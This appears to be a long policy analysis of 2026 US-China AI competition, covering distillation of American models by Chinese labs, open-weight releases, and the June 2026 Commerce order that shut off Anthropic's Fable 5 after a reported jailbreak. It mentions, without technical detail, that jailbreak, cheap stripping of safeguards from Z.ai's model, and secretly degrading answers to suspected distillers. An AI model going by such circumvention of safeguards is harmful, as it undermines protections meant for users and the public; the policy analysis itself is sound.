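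Some details of the agencies' warning are odd. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025, seven months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, which DeepSeek kept updating. The warning also lists gpt-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot used, though OpenAI had published that model for anyone to download. These oddities don't undermine the main accusation, but they are a reason not to treat every detail of the warning as established.

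### How much of China's progress does distillation explain?

The chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China agree with the agencies that much of China's apparent progress depends on abilities extracted from American models. CNAS argues that companies in such a competitive market wouldn't put this much effort into extraction unless it helped them. It also notes that American developers buy expert-written training material in bulk, but few firms in China sell it, so Chinese developers may be getting from Claude what they cannot easily buy at home.

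Moonshot and MiniMax collected enough data to matter. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, estimated in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the two companies had collected between 150 and 400 billion tokens. The institute's own Olmo 3 model used about 20 billion tokens of comparable material. He thought DeepSeek's share was too small to have much effect on its next model.

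Even so, Lambert did not consider distillation crucial to these companies. Developers now get much of a model's ability from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times and training rewards the attempts that succeed. The model has to make those attempts itself, so another model's answers cannot replace them. Researchers have also often found that training a model on a stronger model's answers makes it worse. Lambert uses distillation to build open models, so he has some interest in defending it. But Beren (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, arguing that distillation is a good way to start teaching a model to reason but is far from the main source of Chinese progress, which would not slow down much without it.

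The agencies and Lambert disagree most directly over Kimi K3. According to the agencies, Moonshot trained it on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Lambert wrote in August, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, that Fable 5 had probably come out too late to have any effect. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 five weeks after Fable 5's public release, which is long enough to add some examples near the end of training but too short to build a model around them. So Moonshot may well have taken a lot of data from Fable 5 and gained little from it. The agencies may also have evidence that they cannot publish.

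A researcher could in principle settle the matter by training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, and comparing the results. But as CNAS explains, no outsider has the data, and a realistic test would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Chinese models are better at coding and science than at abstract puzzles, but this doesn't help much, because one would expect the same pattern whether they had copied the skills that are easiest to copy or their developers had concentrated on skills that customers pay for.

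Recent evidence on hacking is just as ambiguous. The House chairmen report that in September an American developer found Z.ai's newest model about as good as Mythos Preview at building complete attacks. That was five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and half a year sooner than scaling01 had expected a Chinese model to catch up. Z.ai could hardly have distilled Mythos Preview, which only vetted organisations could use. But the agencies say Z.ai distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5, which had shown a similar jump in hacking ability. GPT-5.5's safeguards would have blocked many requests for attacks, though distilling its general coding skill could still have helped with hacking. It seems likely that Z.ai did a good part of the work itself.

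Distillation has probably saved some Chinese companies a good deal of time in coding and in work with software tools, and less elsewhere, but it probably does not account for most of what they have achieved. This is a judgement from outside, and the true effect varies by company and could be considerably larger or smaller. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill*, by a recent visitor to most of China's leading laboratories, objects that an accusation against three companies turned into one against the whole country.

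Distillation also matters to the argument over chip controls, because a Chinese company that buys a model's answers is in effect using the American chips that produced them, without importing any. Lambert considers this far easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips. Anthropic concludes that China's rapid progress is poor evidence that chip controls have failed. Anthropic lobbies for tighter controls, so this conclusion serves its interests, but it is right to the extent that distillation works.

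### What the companies and Washington are doing about it

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. The campaigns went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic closed. Anthropic has since tightened its checks on the account types that resellers abused most often, such as those for universities and start-ups. It also looks for suspicious patterns, such as tens of thousands of similar requests about one narrow skill from hundreds of accounts.

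However, each company sees only its own traffic. Amazon, for example, promises customers who use Claude through its cloud service that it will not show their requests to the model's developer. CNAS therefore wants the companies to pool their warning signs, much as social media companies share digital fingerprints of terrorist material. The leading companies have begun to share information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but xAI was not a member in June 2026. Company lawyers also worry that sharing could break antitrust or privacy law, and CNAS asks the government to issue guidance on when those laws allow it.

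A company can also make its models' answers less useful for training other models. Since October 2026, Anthropic has restricted how customers may edit a conversation that contains Claude's recorded reasoning. The restriction covers new accounts on several models and all accounts on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* acknowledges that such edits have legitimate uses.

The NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend going further and "subtly" altering the answers given to suspected distillers, so that they unknowingly train on worse material. Anthropic had already found that hidden changes were unpopular. When it launched Fable 5, one set of safeguards limited help with developing frontier models without telling the user, as a critic complained in *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*. Within days the company apologised and promised that a weaker model would openly take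 over such requests, according to WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Makes Claude Fable Guardrails Visible* (2026). Hiding the changes works better against distillers, who would otherwise notice them and try another account. It also does more harm to honest customers the company suspects by mistake, because they can't tell that the answers are bad.

Congress has been slower. In April 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would direct the government to identify and punish foreign distillers. Hansen was still urging Congress to pass it in mid-November. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, describes a milder proposal from October, under which the government's standards institute would help companies defend themselves.

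The government could also put the accused companies on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that it had not listed any of them for distillation by October. A listing might achieve little, partly because the Commerce Department does not count a model's answers as a controlled item, so a listing doesn't forbid American companies from supplying them. Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military, yet the agencies say it was distilling GPT-5.5 in 2026.

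The Just Security article recommends using the Entity List first, then financial sanctions if the campaigns continue. Unlike closing their accounts, sanctions would make distillation costly for the companies that do it. China could retaliate by withholding rare earths. Sanctions would also be awkward for American companies, which trained their own models on other people's writing, often without permission. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the government's plans would frighten Chinese laboratories.

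Lambert thinks it is almost impossible to stop distillation completely while companies sell access to their models. Companies could keep their best models for their own products, but they would lose a large business. Defences may also matter less as Chinese models improve. Once one Chinese company has trained a model on Claude's outputs and published that model's weights, every other developer can distil from it without an American account.

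### Publishing the weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them to a computer the developer doesn't control. A court can order the developer to take down the original, but it cannot find and erase copies in other countries. Users also change the model, rename it and build it into other products, so after a few months the copies are hard to trace. A company that regrets a release can only decline to publish its next model.

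Opponents of open release say it gives rivals for free what chip controls and security are supposed to deny them. The Cipher Brief's article notes that the Chinese military already uses American open-weight models. The House chairmen say a user can strip the safeguards from Z.ai's newest model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, gave the best-known reply in a July 2024 essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He argued that China is good at espionage and that most technology companies are nowhere near secure enough to stop it. If American companies kept their models closed, he argued, China would steal them anyway, while American start-ups, universities and small businesses would go without. Meta was then the leading American publisher of open-weight models and had an obvious interest in this conclusion.

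The leading open-weight models are now Chinese, which has weakened both arguments. An American company gives China very little by publishing a model no better than those Chinese developers already release. The case against release still applies to frontier models. If Anthropic published the weights of Fable 5.2, Chinese developers could immediately run and study a model that might otherwise take them half a year or more to match.

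Zuckerberg's prediction has come partly true. Chinese companies got some of the abilities of closed American models, but mainly by distilling them, which gave them less than the weights would have. Their use of 24,000 false accounts suggests that theft is harder than Zuckerberg supposed, although Chinese intelligence may have stolen models and kept them to itself. Frontier models have also grown so large that companies have a better chance of noticing when someone copies one. Closing a model therefore seems to delay rivals, even if it doesn't shut them out. The people Zuckerberg expected to go without have turned to Chinese models instead.

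Washington now worries about AI capabilities spreading from China rather than to it. The House chairmen cite reports that an attacker who breached several of South Korea's largest banks in the autumn of 2026 used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. No American rule on publishing weights would have prevented that. If Chinese companies keep publishing models as good at hacking as Z.ai's newest, every state and criminal group will have abilities that Anthropic withheld from the public only months earlier.

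| Route | What closing it requires | Who must act | How well it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | Security at level 4 or 5, with few copies and few people who can reach them | AI companies, with government help on vetting and intelligence; Congress, if the standards are to be compulsory | Probably well against criminals; doubtful against a state that makes one company its top priority |
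| Theft of methods | Dividing up knowledge, vetting staff, and limiting what researchers may discuss and where they may travel | AI companies and their researchers, with government help at the highest levels | Less well than for weights, and strict measures slow research |
| Distillation | Customer checks, detection across companies, less useful answers, and penalties for resellers and the companies behind them | AI and cloud companies, resellers, the Commerce and Treasury departments, Congress, and the governments of countries where resellers operate | Makes it slower and more expensive, but cannot stop it while companies sell access |
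| Open release of American models | A decision not to publish, or a law against publishing | American developers, or Congress | Fully for weights that stay private, though theft and distillation remain possible; not at all for weights already public |
| Open release of Chinese models | A decision by Chinese developers or by Beijing | China | Washington cannot close this route |

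## What happened when Washington barred foreigners from American models?

A foreign company needs an account to distil an American model, so a government could try to prevent distillation by denying accounts to all foreigners. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreigners from its two newest models, although officials were worried about hacking rather than distillation. They lifted the order after 18 days, before any court had decided whether it was legal.

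### From a voluntary scheme to a compulsory licence

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which set up a voluntary scheme for testing powerful models before release. The National Security Agency (NSA) would use classified tests to decide which models were good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could give the government access to such a model up to 30 days before any other outside partner, and could choose those partners together with officials. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, a May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14. The signed version added that nothing in the scheme authorised compulsory licensing of new models.

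Officials had 60 days to work out the details, but Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 seven days in, on 9 June. Like today's versions, the two were a single model, with stronger safeguards on the public Fable 5. Mythos 5 went to a few Project Glasswing partners. The government had told Anthropic that the launch would be the first test of the new order, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

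Amazon researchers soon found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got round some of its safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and that the government acted within about a day. At 5:21 on the afternoon of Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

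The order barred only foreigners, but it took effect immediately and covered those living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An American internet address or bank card doesn't prove that a customer is American. So within hours Anthropic switched off both models for everyone. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, suggests that the complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose. It made American customers notice an order that would otherwise have affected only foreigners.

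### How serious was the flaw?

David Sacks, a former White House AI czar, publicly made the government's case. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Sacks said that the jailbreak could help someone make a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused officials' request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Fox Business reports that officials were concerned that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked Mythos 5's full hacking ability. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" and said the company had not taken the request seriously enough.

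Anthropic disputed nearly all of this. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a narrow technique that had found a few minor, known software flaws. A source close to the company told Fox Business that officials first called without giving any details and asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes. The source also said Anthropic had never refused to fix anything. After two weeks of tests, Anthropic reported that many weaker models could find the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to demonstrate an attack, and every other model the company tried could write it too, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If Anthropic is right, the government was denying foreigners a capability they could already get from a Chinese model.

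Anthropic had a lot to gain by playing the flaw down, and the government's letter gave no evidence. But the way the dispute ended favours Anthropic's version. Officials let Fable 5 return once the company had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. If the technique had really given users access to everything Mythos 5 could do, officials would probably have asked for more. They may also have given in to pressure, though. Some news outlets attributed the reversal to criticism from industry and fear that foreign competitors would gain ground, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. The same article mentions anonymous reports that officials feared a group linked to China would exploit the jailbreak. That fear would explain why they used export law, but nobody has confirmed the reports.

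Nationality was a poor guide to the danger, since an American criminal could use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign one. The order also covered Mythos 5, whose users were partners Anthropic trusted with the abilities that the jailbreak supposedly unlocked. The administration was already quarrelling publicly with Anthropic over military uses of its models. Rozenshtein notes that the administration reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. Rasser thinks an objective observer could reasonably conclude that personal animosity played a part, but argues that even a sound technical case would have needed a proper procedure.

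### The models come back

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. His department had first assessed the danger of the model reaching the wrong people, or "diversion risks", as quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The permission covered those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but it came back first because officials could check who was using it. Fable 5, which had been open to anyone, remained unavailable.

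Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for both models on 30 June. In return, according to The Next Web, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government. Anthropic said it had also committed to giving government testers early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, along with help from its staff and computing power for their research. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with the new filter, which also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often.

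Much of this resembles the scheme of 2 June, which was meant to be voluntary. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, had already said that a government can order companies to provide what they offer voluntarily.

The order probably did little to hold China back. Anthropic already refused to sell there, so the order mainly cut off Americans and customers in friendly countries. It may have kept Moonshot from getting some of the Fable 5 answers that US agencies accuse it of using to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 was offline for about half of the five weeks between its launch and Kimi K3's announcement, which makes it even less likely that its answers contributed much to Kimi K3.

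### Is answering a prompt an export?

Lutnick sent an "is informed" letter. BIS, the Commerce Department's export control office, can use such a letter to tell a single company confidentially that it now needs a licence for something, without first consulting the public on a new rule. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the legal basis for this one novel and uncertain.

The regulation Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence users in particular countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but he applied it to foreigners from every country and did not say what military intelligence use he had in mind. He also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026), four members of Congress, two from each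 party, asked whether the department had carried out the consultation and public notice that this statute requires, and whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard. Anthropic also had a possible defence, because the export rules exempt software that is already widely available.

Even if the rules did cover the two models, the government would have to show that giving someone access to a model is an export. The weights stay on Anthropic's servers, so nobody sends them abroad. To bar foreigners inside the United States from using the models, the department needed the deemed-export rule, which applies only when somebody "releases" technology or source code to a foreign national. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the underlying technology, and that a brief look at an item isn't necessarily one either. It has also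 treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. A Fable 5 user sends a question and receives an answer, but never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. If that is not a release, the department had no authority to stop foreigners in the United States from using the model.

Anthropic's foreign employees are in a different position if they work directly with the weights, which Rozenshtein calls the cleanest fit for export law. But a control on weights alone would not have affected ordinary customers.

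The department could reply that distillation makes access equivalent to release. The Harvard essay counters by comparing distillation to reverse-engineering software. Programmers write source code, and computers run a translated version called object code. The deemed-export rule covers source code but expressly excludes object code, even though a skilled person can, slowly and with difficulty, work back from object code to source code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distilling a model should not count as a release. Distillation is already happening on a large scale, but even a successful distiller never sees the weights or the code.

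The essay also considers other legal routes and rejects them. Rozenshtein had suggested that individual answers might count as technology, which the rules define as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, such as hacking software. Users do receive the answers, so this avoids the argument about release. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves and did not identify any kind of answer or controlled item. The department might instead have put the models on its list of controlled technologies, but the category that would have covered them came from the Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration had abandoned in 2025.

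The Treasury's sanctions powers cover services, and its sanctions on Russia already include some cloud computing. But the sanctions statute protects "informational materials", which might include a model's answers, and the Treasury has no direct equivalent of an "is informed" letter. Another option was a national emergency order on communications technology, but that deals with imports and requires the government to name foreign adversaries.

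Rozenshtein, writing three days after the shutdown, called the government's authority plausible more readily than the Harvard essay did. He too doubted that remote use is an export, and pointed out that the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act in January because existing law did not seem to cover remote use. The government's later conduct suggests the same, since when BIS acted in November against Chinese companies renting chips abroad, it required licences for the chips and not for the rental service.

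Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company that used Anthropic's models, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. It asked the judge to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction against its enforcement, The Next Web (2026) reported the next day. The company dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from its lawyers. The case ended without a ruling, so the government could use the same legal theory again, and a company that received such a letter would again have to decide within hours whether to obey.

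### Choosing the first users

While Fable 5 was still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners that the government had approved. It was the first time the US government had asked for such a limit before a launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI had been showing officials the model for a month. It expected that it might have to release the model in stages, but not that the government would approve each customer and keep the number to around 20, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

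OpenAI complied, but wrote in a blog post that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" (quoted in University of Georgia, *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*). The White House cleared a wider launch after technical tests and talks with the company's executives, according to Holmberg (2026, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*). The public got GPT-5.6 on 9 July, about two weeks after the limited preview began. The restriction was much milder than the one on Anthropic and involved no legal order. But OpenAI had just watched the government shut down a competitor's best model, so it can hardly have felt free to refuse.

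Until then, Anthropic and OpenAI had chosen who got early access to their strongest models. In July CNBC cited two people who said the White House was taking over this choice (republished as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). One source said the government would use a new clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, to decide which companies could get new models. The June executive order had called for a clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes, a much narrower job. A White House official denied that the government approves releases and said that their timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". Both accounts could be true if companies accept the partners that officials prefer.

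The administration finished its testing framework by its 1 August deadline and went through it with leading AI companies three days later. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that the administration did not intend to publish the text and would share the details only with participating companies. The framework covered closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks but did not clearly define "state-of-the-art", according to people briefed on the White House meetings and cited in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Open-weight models are exempt, according to three people familiar with the policy cited in Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett's *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (2026).

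The exemption for open-weight models means officials review models a developer can still withdraw, but not those nobody can recall. The best closed models are more capable, which is a reason to review them first. People quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) point out that a voluntary American scheme was never likely to bring in Chinese developers, who don't need Washington's goodwill. But that doesn't explain why American open-weight models should be exempt too.

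In September more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. They argued that secrecy helps the largest companies, which have seen the rules, while everyone else has to guess. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials had mostly left smaller and open-source developers out of the briefings. As of 10 September, the White House had still not published the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

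The legal position in December 2026 is much the same as it was in June. Testing before release is voluntary, no court has ruled on whether hosted access is an export, and Congress has not passed a law to settle either matter. The two models' successors, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are on sale.

### What could replace emergency orders

Rasser wants Congress to create an agency that reviews the security of frontier models. It would have its own staff and budget, legal power to act in an emergency, and a range of remedies proportionate to the problem. It would treat all developers alike, and it and allied governments could eventually accept each other's findings. Critics will object that the industry would capture the agency or that a president would use it against enemies. Rasser replies that both dangers are worse without one. In June the government acted on one company's unverified report about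 another company's product, then had to weigh the second company's reply without a standard procedure.

This answer is persuasive about the evidence but less so about politics. An agency with its own testers could have tried the jailbreak on older models before anyone sent a letter, and might then have ordered a new filter instead of a licence requirement. But a president who wanted to punish a company could still pressure the agency's head. Rasser's proposed safeguards against capture would have to be strong.

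RUSI's commentary focuses on the rules rather than who enforces them. Under its proposal, governments, developers and outside testers would agree on what different kinds of access mean, what triggers a review, and how an organisation becomes a "trusted partner", and would publish at least part of this. Access would last for a limited time and go no further than the test required. One question it raises is whether a review of hacking ability really needs 30 days or whether that was simply the number the two sides could agree on. It contrasts the American scheme with the EU's AI Act, which gives regulators published legal powers to demand information and evaluate models.

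Publishing standards would take less time than creating a new agency, particularly if the parties began with a few basic ones, as RUSI suggests. Published standards would also have given Anthropic something to cite in June. But they would not have stopped Lutnick, because a voluntary standard cannot bind a government that invokes national security.

Shortly before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment showed unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. After the shutdown, the company repeated that it accepted such a power in principle, but wanted Congress to pass a law setting out a transparent and fair process for using it. This position also suits Anthropic's business, because a large developer can afford the lawyers and testers that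 such a process requires more easily than a small one can.

Members of Congress have made several proposals, including the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan produced in the same week as the June executive order (Khan 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). The later FRONTIER Act, also bipartisan, would put civilians in charge of oversight (Nolan 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). Under the executive order, by contrast, the head of the NSA, a military intelligence agency, decides which models are covered. Civilian officials could explain their decisions more openly, but they would still need the NSA's knowledge of hacking.

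The Remote Access Security Act has got furthest, having passed the House. It would settle part of the legal question by bringing remote use from abroad under export law, but it would not make the government test a claim like Amazon's before acting on it. If Congress passes only this bill, a future commerce secretary could send the same letter on equally thin evidence and would have a better chance of winning in court.

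## When does restricting access weaken the country that restricts?

Restricting access can leave a country worse off if it slows the country's own developers more than the rival's. All restrictions do some harm at home, though few do so as obviously as the US government's order of June 2026, which kept two models from foreigners by taking them away from Americans as well.

### Two delays

Suppose a country leads its rival by L months. If a restriction delays the rival by R months and the country's own developers by H months, the lead becomes L + R − H. The lead grows if R is larger than H and shrinks if R is smaller.

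In an invented example, the United States is seven months ahead and bars all foreigners, including those who work for American developers, from its newest models. The numbers below are also invented.

| Invented circumstances | Delay to the rival (R) | Delay at home (H) | New lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival relies heavily on distilling American models, and American developers employ few foreigners | 3 months | 1 month | 9 months |
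| The rival distils a little, and some researchers at American companies cannot do their jobs | 2 months | 2 months | 7 months |
| The rival's own models are nearly as good, and American developers lose many researchers and customers | 1 month | 4 months | 4 months |

The rule is the same in all three rows, so nobody can tell from its text alone whether it will help.

The two delays also affect each other. A rival that gets half its progress by copying American models will slow down when American developers do. In the last row, the rival would lose another two months, so the lead would fall to six months instead of four. People who think AI is advancing too fast might welcome a delay on both sides, but it wouldn't lengthen the lead.

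A lead in building models is only part of a country's security, because a bank cannot defend itself with a model it cannot use. For computer security, it makes sense to also measure the time between when attackers and defenders get to use a model.

### Defenders without their tools

Two days after the June order, more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives asked the government to lift it. *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions on Anthropic* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that they thought it dangerous to take away the best defensive tools without good reason while America's adversaries were advancing quickly. Some signatories worked for Nvidia, which had agreed to invest in Anthropic.

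Their letter also said that the Mythos models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and that many signatories regularly used other models. They meant that the order would not stop attackers, but it also follows that defenders had substitutes. The gap between models was largest on the hardest work, such as combining several flaws into a complete attack to see whether it succeeds, so defenders lost most there.

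The approved organisations were without Mythos 5 for two weeks, and the public was without Fable 5 for nearly three. Attackers lost at most the same few weeks, and perhaps nothing if they could do the same things with a Chinese model. Judged only by time lost, the order could hardly have set attackers back more than legitimate users. The best argument for the order is that it made Anthropic build a filter against the reported jailbreak, but that depends on believing the officials who said the company had refused to act.

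The harm to defenders was probably small too. The people who maintain open-source software already had hundreds of reported flaws waiting for repair, so a two-week pause in finding more had little effect on them. A six-month restriction would do more harm.

### Researchers born abroad

The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Graylin and Rosenwasser write that the foreign-born share of technical staff at the leading American laboratories is as high as 70 percent, so a ban on foreign nationals would bar many engineers from using their own company's best models.

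*The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), from the Paulson Institute's think tank MacroPolo, uses the country of a researcher's first degree as a rough guide to origin. It covers researchers with papers accepted by NeurIPS, one of the most selective AI conferences. Of those working at American institutions in 2022, 75 percent had taken their first degree in the United States or China. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* puts the Chinese share at 38 percent, which leaves about 37 percent for the United States, so researchers from Chinese universities slightly outnumbered those from American ones.

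These figures overstate how many people a ban would affect. Many researchers with foreign degrees have since become American citizens or permanent residents, whom the deemed-export rule doesn't cover. The sample also comes from a 2022 conference where many of the authors were academics, but the most sought-after industry researchers seem to have similar backgrounds. All 11 recruits Meta named to its new superintelligence laboratory in June 2025 were immigrants, and seven were born in China, according to The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025).

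A researcher who can't use the best model may decide to work somewhere else. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, traced 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who had been at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still there and ten had moved to Chinese companies or universities. This is reassuring, because most stayed through visa delays, a pandemic and accusations of espionage, but nobody had yet barred them from using the best models. A single departure can also matter a great deal. One of the ten, Yang Zhilin, returned to China and founded Moonshot AI.

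China depends less than it used to on people who trained in America. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* cites figures from *The Economist* showing that nearly 70 percent of researchers with Chinese first degrees stayed in China in 2025, more than double the share in 2019. The Hoover Institution (2026) examined the 356 researchers who wrote DeepSeek's seven main papers and found that over half had never had an affiliation outside China. When the United States excludes Chinese researchers, it therefore loses people it already has, while the effect on China shrinks each year.

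Some exclusion is defensible, because people with authorised access are among the most likely to leak a company's methods. But a company can vet individuals and limit what each of them sees. Excluding people by nationality is a crude substitute for that, since American employees can sell secrets too.

### Lost revenue

Companies pay for research partly out of what they earn abroad. Nobody has measured how much losing foreign customers would slow an AI developer, but we can estimate it roughly from the 4.2-fold annual growth in training compute. A developer that lost a fifth of its budget would reach a given size of training run about two months later than planned, and one that lost two-fifths about four months later.

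Those delays are probably overestimated, because AI companies also spend their investors' money and, while chips are scarce, a company that loses foreign customers can use the spare chips to serve Americans or train its next model. Nvidia's results show the same effect. In the quarter when Washington began requiring licences for its H20 chip, the company was unable to ship $2.5 billion worth of H20s, yet its revenue rose 69 percent from a year earlier, to $44.1 billion. Lost sales would hurt much more in a slump, when no other customers were waiting.

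### Allies and customers look elsewhere

The day after the June order, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised that customers could use it regardless of borders. The city government of Rio de Janeiro then published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Sakana, a leading Japanese AI company, promoted its Fugu Ultra as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". The order can have influenced only the timing of the releases and the advertising, because nobody develops a competitive model in a few days, but Graylin and Rosenwasser treat all three as answers to it.

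Larger European plans also appeared around this time. RUSI mentions the European Commission's technological sovereignty package, which includes support for European AI tools, and a plan by British companies, including the arms maker BAE Systems, to design a "fully sovereign" frontier model. Plans like these take months to prepare, so the order didn't cause them, though it strengthened the case for them.

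The link is clearer in France. *Mythos Export Controls?* (Kim 2026) reports that on 16 June Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced that France would adopt a model based on Mistral's technology, saying that recent days had shown the danger of relying on partners' goodwill. He added that France's domestic intelligence agency had chosen a French company to replace Palantir, an American supplier of data-analysis software. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* notes that Germany's domestic intelligence agency has made a similar change. Agencies rarely choose such a supplier in four days, so here too the order may have served mainly as a public justification.

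Other allies mostly wanted their access back. The British government and the EU lobbied for exemptions (Chandler, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of 'sovereign AI' Strategies*), and the European Commission argued that the controls "should not be discriminatory" (Euronews, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). They would probably not have lobbied if Europe had had an equally good model. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that nobody had done anything wrong, but that Canada would be wrong not to diversify.

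Businesses can hedge faster than governments. Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the software company Corridor, said companies were rushing to sign backup contracts with suppliers outside the United States, according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*. Even Palantir advised customers around the world to use open-weight models so that they could "control their fate". Such contracts may cost American developers little at first, because a customer can keep a backup and never use it, but they make it easier for customers to leave later.

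The most dramatic evidence that customers are leaving comes from OpenRouter, where Chinese models have risen from almost nothing to a majority of use. Most of that rise came before June, so the order can't explain it. OpenRouter's data also covers only traffic through its marketplace, and large companies often buy directly from Anthropic, OpenAI or a cloud provider. The data measures tokens rather than spending, which favours cheap models used for bulk work.

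The figures also vary widely from week to week. Global Times' *Chinese AI models sweep top spots in major rankings* (2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper, reports that Chinese models processed 34.25 trillion tokens in the week of 3 August, against 9.17 trillion for American ones. That is 79 percent of the two countries' total, down from about 87 percent a week earlier, before use of American models more than doubled. OpenRouter's figures are good evidence that developers who shop around often choose Chinese models, but they provide very little evidence about the whole market and even less about why customers moved.

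The worst result of alienating allies might be losing their help with chip controls. The German Marshall Fund points out that Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea supply essential parts of the AI industry, including the machines that make advanced chips, and that no control on frontier AI will work without them. None of them has threatened to sell those machines to China over access to a model. But if they did loosen their controls, Washington would have weakened the chip restrictions, its most effective, for the sake of much less effective limits on access to models.

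### American companies that run Chinese models

Some of the customers choosing Chinese models are American. The joint investigation that the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China published in November 2026 examined three of them. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) summarises what they told investigators:

- Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.
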